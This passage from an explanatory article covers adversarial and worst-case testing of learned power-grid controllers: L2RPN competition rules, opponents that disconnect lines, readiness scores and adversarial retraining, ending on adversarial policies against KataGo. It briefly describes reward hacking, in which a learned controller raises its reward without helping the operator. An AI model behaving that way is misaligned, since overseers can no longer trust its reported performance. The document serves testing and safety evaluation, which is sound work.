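# Adversarial and worst-case testing of learned power-grid controllers before deployment

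## Learned grid controllers and why average performance is not enough

A learned grid controller is a program that turns measurements of a power grid into control actions, such as opening a line or raising a generator's output. It learns how to do this through machine learning rather than following rules an engineer wrote. Researchers build such controllers in simulators and usually report an average score over many simulated days or weeks. In adversarial and worst-case testing, the tester instead searches for the conditions in which the controller performs worst, then assesses how bad the outcome is and how easily those conditions could arise.

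### How overloads spread, and the N-1 rule

Electricity spreads over all the paths between generators and customers, with more of it on the paths of lower resistance, so an operator cannot send it from a chosen power station to a chosen town. Current heats a line, and the heat grows with the square of the current. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hot metal expands and the line sags until it is close enough to the ground for the current to flash over to earth, and gives this as the cause of the 2003 North American blackout. Each line therefore has a thermal limit. It can exceed the limit for a short while, but it has to come out of service unless its load is reduced.

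The power the line carried then shifts to its neighbours. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), connect a power station to a city that draws 240 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. If lightning disables one line, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Unless someone acts within minutes, one of them fails too, the last line is left with the full 240 MW, and the city loses power. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade.

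To prevent this, the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. In the example, the rule caps the transfer at 200 MW, although the three lines could together carry 300 MW. It applies to line flows, voltages and the balance of generation and demand, and it requires operators to act before a fault happens. It does not cover two independent faults at the same moment.

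Kelly and colleagues rank the operator's remedies by cost. The cheapest are switching lines in or out and splitting or joining the busbars inside a substation (the metal bars to which lines, generators and loads connect). Redispatch costs more, and load shedding is the last resort. The cheap remedies are harder to choose well because there are so many options. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) report in *RL2Grid* that a two-busbar substation with L lines, G generators and D loads has 2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1 possible reconfigurations. Four lines, two generators and one load give 55, and a large substation can have more than 65,000.

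The number of options grows even faster when actions at several substations are combined. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, of part of its 110-kilovolt network where new solar parks were expected to overload the lines. With only seven controllable substations, there are about 200 ways to reconfigure one of them, 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all the three-substation options for a single moment would take about a week. Learned controllers are meant to find good options without this exhaustive search.

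### Two ways to obtain a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the controller receives the state of the grid (generation, demand, line loadings, which lines are in service) and picks an action. The simulator then returns the next state and a numerical reward. The controller's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, is commonly a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An untrained controller can't be allowed to experiment on a live transmission grid, so its experience is limited to what the designers put into the simulator.

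TenneT's study shows why learned controllers are appealing. On one simulated day of a near-future scenario, a "greedy" program tried all of the roughly 200 single-substation changes at each step and took the best one for that moment. This reduced the overloads but did not eliminate them. A reinforcement-learning controller eliminated them all by reconfiguring two or three substations in a sequence that helped later in the day. A test of one day on one small network does not establish how reliable the controller is.

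The other way starts from an optimiser that gives good answers too slowly. The engineer runs it offline on many situations, records its answer to each, and fits a fast function, typically a neural network, to the pairs. Hidalgo-Gonzalez (2020), in *Learning and Control Systems for the Integration of Renewable Energy*, used a linear function instead to control frequency on a twelve-bus grid whose inertia (the spinning mass that resists sudden changes of frequency) varied with the share of wind and solar power. Solving the optimal-control problem in real time can be intractable on a large grid. The fitted controller came close to the optimiser's performance, but it still needed an extra control term, virtual inertia, to keep the system stable when inertia was low.

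A tester can measure an imitator's error in any situation that the optimiser can solve, because the optimiser's solution serves as a reference answer. Formal verification can sometimes also bound the imitator's output over a whole set of inputs. A reinforcement-learning policy often has no reference answer, so the tester has to judge it by what happens to the grid.

### Tasks and testbeds

Topology control, which includes line switching, has drawn most of the public competition effort. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys it in 119 pages. Voltage regulation is a separate task in which the controller keeps the voltage at every bus near its nominal value by adjusting reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The other common task is redispatch, together with the curtailment of wind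 and solar output. Its actions are continuous quantities, unlike the discrete choices in topology control.

Most of the topology work uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator designed and released by RTE, the French transmission operator. It computes alternating-current power flows and enforces thermal limits, generator ramp rates, and waiting times before a disconnected line can be reconnected. RTE and partners used it to run the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions between 2019 and 2023. The first used a 14-bus grid and involved only topology changes, and a controller scored zero if the network failed. From 2020 the organisers added larger grids and redispatch. One track disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, another changed the mix of energy sources between training and test, and the 2021 edition also required controllers to output a confidence level for their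 actions. Viebahn and colleagues noted in 2022 that even the best entries failed in over 30% of the test scenarios.

The winners among those entries added reinforcement learning to expert rules and brute-force simulation that checked candidate actions. Few of the entries were neural networks alone, so testing only the network would not test the full controller that people propose to run.

RL2Grid, a benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, standardises this material into 39 tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. Each episode covers a month in five-minute steps. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms: a term for each step the grid survives, a term for spare line capacity (negative when lines overload), and a term for the cost of redispatch and energy losses. Some tasks include an "opponent" that disconnects randomly chosen lines, which is a much milder test than an opponent that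 searches for the line whose loss does the most harm.

### How far operators have gone

Published accounts describe learned controllers that advise a human operator, mostly in research. TenneT's project was a first step towards decision support, in which the software proposes actions and the operator decides which are acceptable. In 2022, Viebahn and colleagues called reinforcement learning for such support a research niche that had not been substantially deployed. In 2025, Marchesini and colleagues, including staff of RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, still wrote that human operators change the topology manually, based on past practice. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that work in real environments was rare and mainly concerned the energy management of buildings, where mistakes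 do little harm. A grid company could be running a learned controller without having published anything about it.

Restricting a learned controller to an advisory role provides limited protection, because operators often decide under hard time limits. A person who could not search 600,000 configurations unaided cannot check in a minute that the proposed one is sound. If the bad advice comes in a rare emergency, operators have the least time to question it.

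### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose two controllers, A and B, are tested on the same hundred day-long scenarios. A sheds 1% of demand in every scenario. B sheds nothing in ninety-nine of them and blacks out the whole grid for the day in the hundredth. Both serve 99% of demand on average. If the reward is demand served, reinforcement learning values them equally, because it maximises the expected total reward. Yet the worst day leaves 1% of demand unserved under A and 100% under B.

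A short test can even rank the wrong controller higher. If B fails in one scenario in a hundred, fifty scenarios drawn at random will miss the failure with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%, and B will then score higher than A. An opponent that chooses scenarios deliberately needs to find only one in which B fails.

Real results show the same pattern. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers on the 14-bus grid that plan ahead by searching through sequences of actions. Their best version survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43%, and they regard the benchmark as effectively solved. The standard deviation across scenarios is 515 steps. Because no run can last longer than 8,064 steps, the mean and standard deviation together give a minimum for the largest shortfall. The average shortfall is 127 steps, and the average of the squared shortfalls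 is 127² + 515². The average of the squares cannot exceed the largest shortfall times 127, so the largest shortfall is at least (127² + 515²)/127, or about 2,200 steps. At five minutes a step, at least one four-week run ended in a blackout more than a week early. The published average is also favourable, because it takes the best point of each of four training runs.

Safety limits can also be defined as averages. Su and colleagues distinguish instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, from cumulative ones, which bound a sum or mean over time. They point out in their review that most power-system limits must hold at every instant, though brief excursions are tolerable for some voltages and line loadings. Cumulative constraints are easier to build into training, but a controller can satisfy one and still violate an instantaneous limit. For example, a line that runs at 90% of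 its limit for twenty-three hours and at 130% for one has a mean loading of under 92%, but it may trip during the overloaded hour.

### Where the bad cases come from

Testers divide the problem into categories that come from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents with machine-learning systems into five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight that takes too much time or money to apply often, unsafe exploration during training, and distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training. *Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of taxonomy to the grid. It focuses on four "concrete safety problems", illustrates them with one case in frequency regulation and one in distribution system control, and describes measures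 to mitigate them.

Unsafe exploration is mostly not a concern for a controller that trains only in a simulator and then stops learning, but distributional shift and reward hacking remain. In an electricity market, people also change their behaviour in response to the controller, a problem the 2016 list does not treat separately. A tester therefore has to examine the grid, the market participants and the reward.

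Grids change over timescales from minutes to decades as lines fail, maintenance removes others for weeks, and new solar parks reverse flows that had been stable for years. A policy fitted to last year's patterns still produces an action in each new situation, and the action itself doesn't show that the situation is new. For this reason, Hidalgo-Gonzalez argues that the use of learning algorithms has to be tied to the operator's planning cycles, so that what the controller learned stays adequate as the system changes. Su and colleagues warn that differences between the simulator and the real grid may also undermine methods that guarantee the grid's limits in theory, including shields that block unsafe actions at run time.

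Unlike the weather, market participants can profit by adapting to a controller. In redispatch, grid operators pay some generators to produce more and others to produce less. If a learned controller tends to relieve a certain line by calling on the same plant, the plant's owner can notice the pattern and raise the price, or schedule output to make the call more likely. Training data collected before the controller was deployed don't include this response, and neither does a simulator that replays fixed generation schedules.

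The reward can fail even if the grid doesn't change and no one adapts, because it is only a proxy for what the operator wants. Kelly and colleagues advise that it should reflect the ultimate goal, but allow that a hand-crafted reward may train better in practice. In experiments by Zetto and colleagues, a controller trained with a plain reward for survival reached 7,937 steps, while the same design peaked at 4,484 with a composite reward that mixed several objectives. That loss shows up in the average. A controller that raises its reward in ways that don't help the operator is harder to catch, because the reward is the only number reported in training, and it is rising.

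## Defining failure and the limits on the opponent

Before searching for conditions in which a controller fails, a tester has to define failure and specify which disturbances the opponent may cause, because the same controller can pass under one set of rules and fail under another. One well-documented set of rules comes from the robustness track of the 2020 L2RPN competition, which ran every entry against an opponent on a 36-substation grid. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, by Omnes, Marot and Donnot of RTE (2020), describes the opponent and the results.

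### The event that counts as failure

In the L2RPN competitions, a run stops at the "game over" event. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the 2020 edition, defines this as the loss of any consumption at a substation. Van der Sar and colleagues also count the isolation of a generator. Under either definition, cutting off one town ends the run just as a blackout of the whole grid does, so if the size of the failure matters, the tester must also record the lost megawatts.

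Overloads lead to game over only indirectly, through line disconnections. By default, Grid2Op disconnects a line once it has exceeded its limit for more than three five-minute steps, or immediately if its loading passes 150%. The RL2Grid benchmark allows two steps. Developers can change these settings, and one of the 2019 winners began training with values under which lines never disconnected. The specification therefore has to state the values. Marchesini and colleagues write that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, so a controller that often leaves lines overloaded for ten minutes could survive every simulated run and still be unacceptable in a control room.

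RL2Grid counts such lapses with two separate costs. The first adds 1 for each step in which generation falls short of demand and another 1 if part of the grid separates from the rest, and it must total zero over a run. The second adds 1 per step for each line that is overloaded or that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload, and its total must stay below a chosen threshold. For example, two lines that are each overloaded for two steps add 4. A line at 101% of its limit adds as much as one at 149%, so recording the highest loading is also useful.

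Voltage failures need their own definition. In the L2RPN competitions, the simulator handles voltage control and the balance of generation and demand, so a good result there is not evidence that a controller can do either. To test a voltage controller, the tester has to specify the buses, the permitted voltage band and how long a bus may stay outside it, for example "no bus outside 95–105% of its nominal voltage for more than one minute".

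If the controller only advises an operator, a failure without warning is worse than a failure with one. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 competition, which scored the two kinds of failure differently. A controller could raise an alarm, which counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Each alarm used up part of a budget that refilled at 1.5 alarms a day, so raising alarms constantly was a poor strategy. A completed run scored 100 and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The two best entries each completed 16 of the 24 week-long runs. Each failed the other eight, and one gave a valid warning in five of those failures and the other in four.

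### What the opponent may do

An opponent that could disconnect a line at every step would soon bring down any grid, and testers would learn nothing about the controller. Omnes and colleagues therefore let their opponent disconnect only one line in each 24-hour period, for four hours. The controller could not reconnect the line during that time.

The opponent could disconnect only ten lines, all of which the simulated maintenance schedule also took out of service. The designers wanted controllers to face outages they had already encountered, but this restriction made the test easier. The opponent never disconnected the other 49 of the 36-substation grid's 59 lines, and it never disconnected a generator, although the N-1 rule covers generators too. A controller could do well in this test and still fail after the loss of a line that had never been out in training.

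The schedule also limits how many situations the test covers. A week-long run contains at most seven attacks, so the 24 runs of the official test contain at most 168 attacks, or about 17 for each line. Those 17 attacks have to represent the loss of that line in every season, at every hour and under every pattern of wind and solar output.

A specification should say what each side can observe. This opponent received the same observation of the grid as the controller, including the loading of every line, but it had no access to the controller's policy and did not adapt to it. The controller could simulate the effect of its own actions on the current state of the grid, but it could not foresee attacks. Entrants could train against the same opponent beforehand, so the competition measured resistance to a familiar opponent. To measure resistance to unfamiliar opponents, a tester has to keep at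 least one out of training.

Even a random opponent can be predictable. Under the 2020 rules, a controller that had come through an attack was safe until the next 24-hour period began, and it could in principle learn to exploit this. The organisers changed the timing in 2021. Attacks then came at random intervals, once a day on average, and lasted between two and eight hours. For fairness, every entrant faced the same attack times and durations. The attacked lines could still differ, because the opponent chose them based on line loadings, which depend on the controller's earlier actions. Two controllers may therefore face attacks of unequal difficulty, which is one reason to repeat the runs. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), for example, repeated the 24 scenarios with thirty random seeds in *Managing power grids through topology actions*.

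### Danger against an even spread of attacks

Within these limits, the most damaging opponent would probably attack the same few lines again and again. Omnes and colleagues did not want this, because real outages are more evenly spread and because entrants would have learned to defend those few lines and neglect the others. They wrote the compromise as a formula. The ideal opponent minimises the expected value of

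R + μδ,

where R is the controller's total reward over the run, δ is the difference between the number of attacks on the most-attacked line and on the least-attacked line, and μ sets how much the difference matters. If μ is zero, the opponent cares only about damage. If μ is very large, it spreads its attacks evenly whatever the damage.

They used a simple rule, the weighted-random opponent, instead of solving this problem. Solving it would have meant training an opponent, which would have required reliable and varied controllers to train against. The weighted-random opponent picks the time of each day's attack at random, then picks line i with probability proportional to ρᵢ/αᵢ, where ρᵢ is the line's present loading as a fraction of its limit and αᵢ is its average loading over time. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021)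 later used a learned opponent.

Suppose that line A usually runs at 80% of its limit and is now at 88%, while line B usually runs at 30% and is now at 45%. If the opponent weighted lines by present loading alone, it would pick A about two times in three. Dividing each line's loading by its average gives weights of 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the opponent picks B 58% of the time. It therefore tends to attack lines carrying more than usual, which are not always the lines closest to their limits. Because each line's weight averages 1 over time, the attacks spread fairly evenly over a long test.

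This design is sensible for ranking competitors but weak for finding the worst case. In theory, a controller that withstands the most damaging permitted opponent withstands every permitted opponent. Surviving the weighted-random rule does not guarantee this, because the rule may never remove the most harmful line at the most harmful hour.

### Three scores for readiness

Surviving an attack shows that the controller coped with that outage at that moment, but not that the grid met the N-1 rule throughout. To measure N-1 compliance, Omnes and colleagues ran the controllers without an opponent and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines in turn. Line i scored Sᵢ = 1 if its loss caused no overload and Sᵢ = 0 otherwise. The paper compares three ways of combining the ten scores into one number.

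The plain sum, ΣSᵢ, treats all lines alike. The minimum of the Sᵢ depends only on the worst line. Their own proposal is a weighted sum that puts the lines in order from the lowest score to the highest and gives the line in position j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1)),

where n is the number of lines. A larger λ moves the score closer to the minimum, and λ = 0 gives the plain sum. They chose λ so that the worst 20% of lines carry 95% of the weight.

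With ten lines, the worst 20% is two lines. Each weight is r = exp(−λ/9) times the one before, so the first two carry a share of (1 − r²)/(1 − r¹⁰) of the total. Setting this to 0.95 gives r ≈ 0.224 and λ ≈ 13.5. The worst line then carries about 78% of the weight and the next about 17%. If each score is scaled so that a fully prepared grid gets 1, the results are:

| Lines whose loss causes an overload | Plain sum | Minimum | Weighted sum |
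|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.90 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 |

A grid that breaks the N-1 rule looks nearly perfect under the plain sum. The minimum reveals the violation but not whether one line is at fault or all ten. The weighted sum drops sharply at the first failure and still distinguishes one failure from two.

The weighted sum can mislead when averaged over time, which is how Omnes and colleagues report it. Suppose controller A always leaves exactly one line whose loss would cause an overload. Under controller B, 80% of the time no single line loss would cause an overload, but in the other 20% the loss of any of five lines would. Both average 0.90 on the plain sum. On the weighted sum, A averages 0.22 and B averages 0.80, so B looks far better even though its vulnerable periods may come when demand is highest. In the experiments, scores tended to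 fall as load rose. A tester should therefore report the worst hours alongside the average.

All three scores also leave out the controller's response to an outage. Because the simulation checks for overloads before the controller can act, the scores measure how well it prepares for an outage but not how well it recovers.

### What the opponent revealed

Omnes and colleagues ran four strong entries and two simple baselines under the rules of two 2020 competitions, which differed mainly in whether there was an opponent. On the competition scale, −100 is an immediate blackout, 0 is the result of doing nothing, and 80 is a completed run, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs.

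| Controller | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner of the robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second place | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China, third place | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, entry to the earlier competition without an opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnecting lines only | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Doing nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the opponent cut the earlier Baidu entry's score by two-thirds and the later one's by a seventh. The third-placed controller had the best score of all without an opponent but fell behind the other two robustness entries with one, so a tester who left out the opponent would have chosen the wrong controller.

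Omnes and colleagues do not credit training against an opponent for the difference, because they had only one strong controller from the other competition to compare. All three robustness entries had access to an opponent, yet the third-placed entry still lost almost 29 points. Small gaps between scores also deserve caution, because Huawei's entry scored 52.42 in this re-run but 46.89 on the official leaderboard.

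A high competition score did not always mean a high readiness score. Baidu's winner was the best prepared on almost all 24 scenarios, and for each of the ten lines, it was less likely to suffer an overload after an outage than the baseline that only reconnects lines. But Huawei's controller was no better prepared than that baseline for most of the week, despite a competition score almost five times as high. The authors think it relied on correcting problems after they arose. That can work against one outage a day on ten known lines, but the grid then depends on the controller acting correctly within minutes of every outage, which the N-1 rule does not allow.

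### Which baselines to run

A controller's score is hard to interpret unless simpler methods are run on the same test. Doing nothing is the minimum comparison. On the 14-bus grid, Zetto and colleagues found that a controller trained with a standard method, the deep Q-network, survived 1.1% of the steps, while one that did nothing survived 10.5%, so the trained controller's actions did more harm than good. If doing nothing is enough to survive most of the test, the scenarios are too easy for the test to show much about any controller.

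The next baseline is to reconnect lines as soon as this is allowed. Many learned controllers include this rule, and most also stay idle while every line is comfortably below its limit. Such rules can account for much of a controller's performance. On RL2Grid's easiest 14-bus task, Marchesini and colleagues raised a deep Q-network's survival rate from 0.07 to 0.86 by making it stay idle while loadings were under 95%. To find out what the learning contributes, a tester has to keep these rules and replace only the learned part.

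A model-based controller, which simulates candidate actions and picks the best, is the most demanding comparison. Huawei's team built one in 2020 as a step towards its entry. According to the retrospective by Marot and colleagues, this expert search over about 200 actions scored 40 to 45, a neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and the same network after reinforcement learning scored close to 50. Learning therefore raised the score, but by much less than a comparison with doing nothing would suggest. Van der Sar and colleagues report that brute-force search combined with an optimiser came second in the 2022 competition. The third-placed entry also used no learning. It tried 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions, combined with redispatch, and took the one that most reduced the highest line loading.

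The baselines need the same time limit as the controller, because speed is a large part of the reason to use a learned controller. The 2019 competition gave entrants 20 minutes per scenario, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), and a controller that ran over got no score. A model-based baseline with unlimited time is still useful for checking whether a good action existed.

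### Tests that are too hard, too easy or incomplete

Failing a scenario is not evidence against a controller if no controller could have survived it. In the 2020 robustness track, there were nine scenarios out of 24 that no entry finished. Marot and colleagues later examined these nine and judged that four looked survivable with topology changes alone and that three would also have needed redispatch. The other two looked nearly impossible to survive without voltage control or load shedding, neither of which the competition offered.

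Such judgements are uncertain. One of the two "nearly impossible" scenarios was a week in December in which Baidu's controller survived the loss of a very high-voltage line by taking 20 actions in four hours. It failed at a later attack, which a human could most probably have solved, according to the same retrospective. A firmer check is to give a slow optimiser the full schedule of outages in advance. The scenario is survivable if the optimiser keeps the grid running, but a failure is inconclusive because a better optimiser might succeed.

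Weak opponents are harder to notice, because controllers do well against them. Marchesini and colleagues recommend replacing random opponents, such as the one in RL2Grid, with exhaustive outage tests or opponents tailored to the controller. Old opponents can also become too easy as developers get to know them. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) still used the 2020 competition, with its 24 weekly episodes and random attacks on heavily loaded lines. One way to detect a weak opponent is to run the baselines with and without it and see whether their survival times differ much.

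The results also mislead if the tester drops hard scenarios without saying so. Dropping some can be reasonable. In the 2020 competition's other track, which varied the share of renewable energy, three scenarios began with so many overloads that no controller could have prepared for them, and Marot and colleagues proposed a rule to filter out such "hot starts". But a controller that finishes every robustness scenario except the nine that defeated all the entrants survives 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. If the tester removes those nine as "infeasible", its survival rate becomes 100%. Almost all of the nine were in winter, when demand on that grid is highest, so the tester would also have removed much of the season that matters most.

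*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) handles this better. Its controller completed 96.5% of its one-week scenarios, and the paper marks the 35 it could never complete, so readers can see which grid conditions it failed under. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reserved two of its 20 scenarios for the test, both known to be very hard for a controller that does nothing. A tester who has to exclude scenarios should fix the rule for excluding them before running the controller, and should report how many were excluded and the results with and without them.

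## Testing against line outages and other grid changes

Testers can choose outages at random, try every outage in turn, or train an opponent to find the most harmful ones. These tests differ widely in strength and in the effort they require, so it makes sense to start with the easiest and move to a stronger one only when the controller passes.

### From replayed history to a trained opponent

The weakest test replays recorded or simulated patterns of demand and generation on a grid where no line fails unexpectedly. Zetto and colleagues reported a 98.43% survival rate from a test of this kind. They held back 10% of their 1,004 four-week scenarios for the 14-bus grid to measure performance. Testing on held-back scenarios shows whether a controller has memorised its training data, but not how it performs during an outage.

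A more demanding test disconnects lines at random. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent disconnects a random line from a preset list for a set time, then has to wait before it attacks again. This finds weaknesses that show up often but can miss rare ones. Suppose losing one line in twenty causes a blackout, but only during one hour in ten. Each random outage then has a 1-in-200 chance of revealing the problem, and a hundred of them have a 61% chance of missing it.

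A sweep of all single outages would find it. The tester saves the state of the grid at, say, every hour of every scenario, disconnects each line in turn from that state, and lets the controller respond. (Omnes and colleagues compute their readiness scores from a similar sweep of ten lines, but theirs stops before the controller can act.) For the 59 lines of the 36-substation grid and 24 week-long scenarios, an hourly sweep has 24 × 168 × 59 cases, or about 238,000. Following each case for four simulated hours takes 11.4 million steps, or about 32 hours of computing at a hundredth of a second per step. The sweep should also include generator outages.

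There are too many possible sequences of outages to test them all in a sweep. If an opponent can remove any of ten lines at each of 17 moments in a three-day run, there are 10¹⁷ possible sequences. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning instead learns from past attempts which outages do the most harm in which conditions. This is the strongest of the four tests if the training works, but a poorly trained opponent may miss serious failures, and testers can't tell from the results that it has.

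### How the opponent learns

*Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) proposed training two neural networks against each other in a simulated power system. One, the attacker, is trained to worsen the system's performance, and the other, the defender, to maintain it. Each has its own measurements and controls, and neither has information about the other. The implementation was preliminary, but the idea suits testing because the attacker adapts to the defender and the experiment is still repeatable.

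Three years later, in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained opponents against winning controllers from the L2RPN competitions. They froze the controller, so its reactions were part of the grid's behavior from the opponent's perspective. At each step the opponent observed the topology, generation, demand and line flows, and could then disconnect one line from a permitted list of about a sixth of the grid's lines. The controller saw the grid with that line missing and responded, and the simulator advanced. After an attack the opponent had to wait 50 steps, or four hours and ten minutes, which allowed about 17 attacks in a three-day run.

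The opponent's reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The controller earns C − c at each step while the grid is running, where c is the cost of energy losses and redispatch and C is the cost of a blackout, and it earns nothing after a blackout. If θ stands for the controller's parameters, θ′ for the opponent's, and J(θ, θ′) for the controller's expected total reward, the opponent looks for

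min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′), with θ fixed.

An early blackout removes the rewards from all remaining steps, so it is usually the opponent's best result. The opponent is a small neural network with three layers of 128 units. Pan and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The opponent is used in two ways. In the white-box version, it trains against the same controller it will later attack. This version is defined as having access to the controller's parameters, but the opponent learns only from the effects of its attacks, so a tester who can run the controller without seeing inside it could train an opponent the same way. In the transferred version, the tester trains an opponent against a substitute controller and then uses it on the real one, which is useful when a supplier allows only a few test runs.

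### What it did to two competition winners

Pan and colleagues tested two controllers that won in the 2020 competition, one from KAIST, a Korean university, and one from Baidu, which won the robustness track. The larger grid in their tests is the 36-substation part of the 118-bus grid, where a run lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the number of steps before a blackout, averaged over ten scenarios.

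| Controller and grid | No outages | Random | Weighted-random | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14-bus | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| Baidu, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

The KAIST controller's reward was scaled so that doing nothing on an undisturbed grid scores 0 and a fully optimised grid scores 100. On the larger grid, its reward fell from 41.2 without outages to −67.6 under random outages and −80.8 under the trained opponent. Random outages alone caused 89% of the drop seen under the trained opponent. The controller lasted only about four and a half hours under random outages, so the trained opponent could reduce the reward only a little further.

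The trained opponent made more difference to Baidu's controller, which coped better with random outages. The controller lasted 104 steps under random outages but only seven steps, or 35 minutes, under the trained opponent. It lasted longer under the weighted-random opponent than under plain random outages, perhaps because its developers had access to that opponent during the competition.

In most runs, the trained opponent caused a blackout with a single outage. A sweep of single outages would probably have found the same weaknesses, and would also have shown how many lines and hours were dangerous. Training an opponent is more worthwhile once a controller survives the sweep, because any remaining failures would involve a sequence of outages.

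Some of the blackouts may have been unavoidable. Pan and colleagues removed from the opponent's list any line whose loss blacked out the grid immediately. This is reasonable when testing a controller, but the tester should report any such line because it means the grid itself breaks the N-1 rule. In another study, described in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the researchers found that losing some lines made their network almost inoperable, and they chose their own list of lines to attack. Scores from studies with different lists are not comparable.

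### Opponents trained against other controllers

To test transfer, Pan and colleagues trained opponents against three controllers on the same grid and ran each opponent against all three. The second controller, from a team they call Nanyang, came third in the competition that KAIST won. The third was a baseline that uses a variant of the deep Q-network. Each cell gives the reward, with the number of steps survived in brackets.

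| Opponent trained against | KAIST | Nanyang | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no opponent) | 47.9 (790) | 2.7 (451) | −80.5 (128) |
| KAIST | −81.7 (18) | −64.9 (98) | −91.2 (27) |
| Nanyang | −49.2 (118) | −50.6 (186) | −92.2 (27) |
| Baseline | −23.1 (444) | −6.8 (409) | −94.1 (25) |

The opponent trained against KAIST's controller cut KAIST's score from 47.9 to −81.7 and Nanyang's from 2.7 to −64.9. The paper concludes that the controller with the better undisturbed score is probably the more brittle. But this comparison is unequal, because the opponent was not trained against Nanyang's controller. When each controller faces the opponent trained against the other, KAIST's does slightly better. Against the baseline's opponent, which was trained against neither, Nanyang's controller had the better reward but survived fewer steps.

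The conclusion is better supported if each controller is judged by its worst score against any opponent, which is −81.7 for KAIST and −64.9 for Nanyang. Choosing by the undisturbed scores would again select the wrong controller.

Nanyang's worst score came from the opponent trained against KAIST's controller. The opponent trained against Nanyang's own controller did less harm, so its training had not found the most damaging attacks. The harm a trained opponent does is therefore only a lower limit on the possible harm, so a tester should run every available opponent against every controller.

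The opponent trained against the baseline controller transferred badly to the others. The baseline blacks out early even on an undisturbed grid, so an opponent can learn little from attacking it. The opponent trained against KAIST did severe damage to all three controllers, which Pan and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned which lines are critical to the grid rather than weaknesses specific to one controller. A strong controller is therefore the best substitute to train against when the opponent will be used to test a different controller.

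### Retraining against the opponent

Developers can try to repair a controller by adversarial training, in which an opponent attacks the controller while it learns. In its full form, this means finding

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′),

that is, the controller with the highest reward against whichever opponent harms it most. One way to approach this is to alternate, training a new opponent each time the controller improves. Pan and colleagues cited evidence that alternation converges slowly and doesn't make policies more robust, and they kept a single opponent fixed instead. They trained the KAIST controller for 100 epochs without an opponent and for another 100 with one. For comparison, they did the same with random and weighted-random opponents. The table gives the steps survived.

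| Opponent used in retraining | No outages | Random | Weighted-random | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted-random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining against the trained opponent improved the controller's results in every column. The repaired controller completed all 864 steps in every undisturbed scenario, and its undisturbed reward rose from 41.2 to 56.3. Retraining against random outages improved results against random outages but not against the trained opponent, and may have made the controller weaker against that opponent. The differences of 10 or 20 steps in the last column are hard to interpret because the same unrepaired controller survived 35 steps in the earlier experiment and 46 in this one.

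Even the repaired controller failed the hardest test, against the trained opponent. It averaged a reward of −39.0 and blacked out after 333 steps, less than 28 hours into a three-day run, although it had practised against a trained opponent for 100 epochs. The paper doesn't report a test with a new opponent trained against the repaired controller, which might have caused a blackout much sooner, and it leaves alternating training to future work.

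### Why a repaired controller needs a new opponent

The clearest evidence on this point comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won over 97% of their games against KataGo, although they lost to human amateurs and were trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

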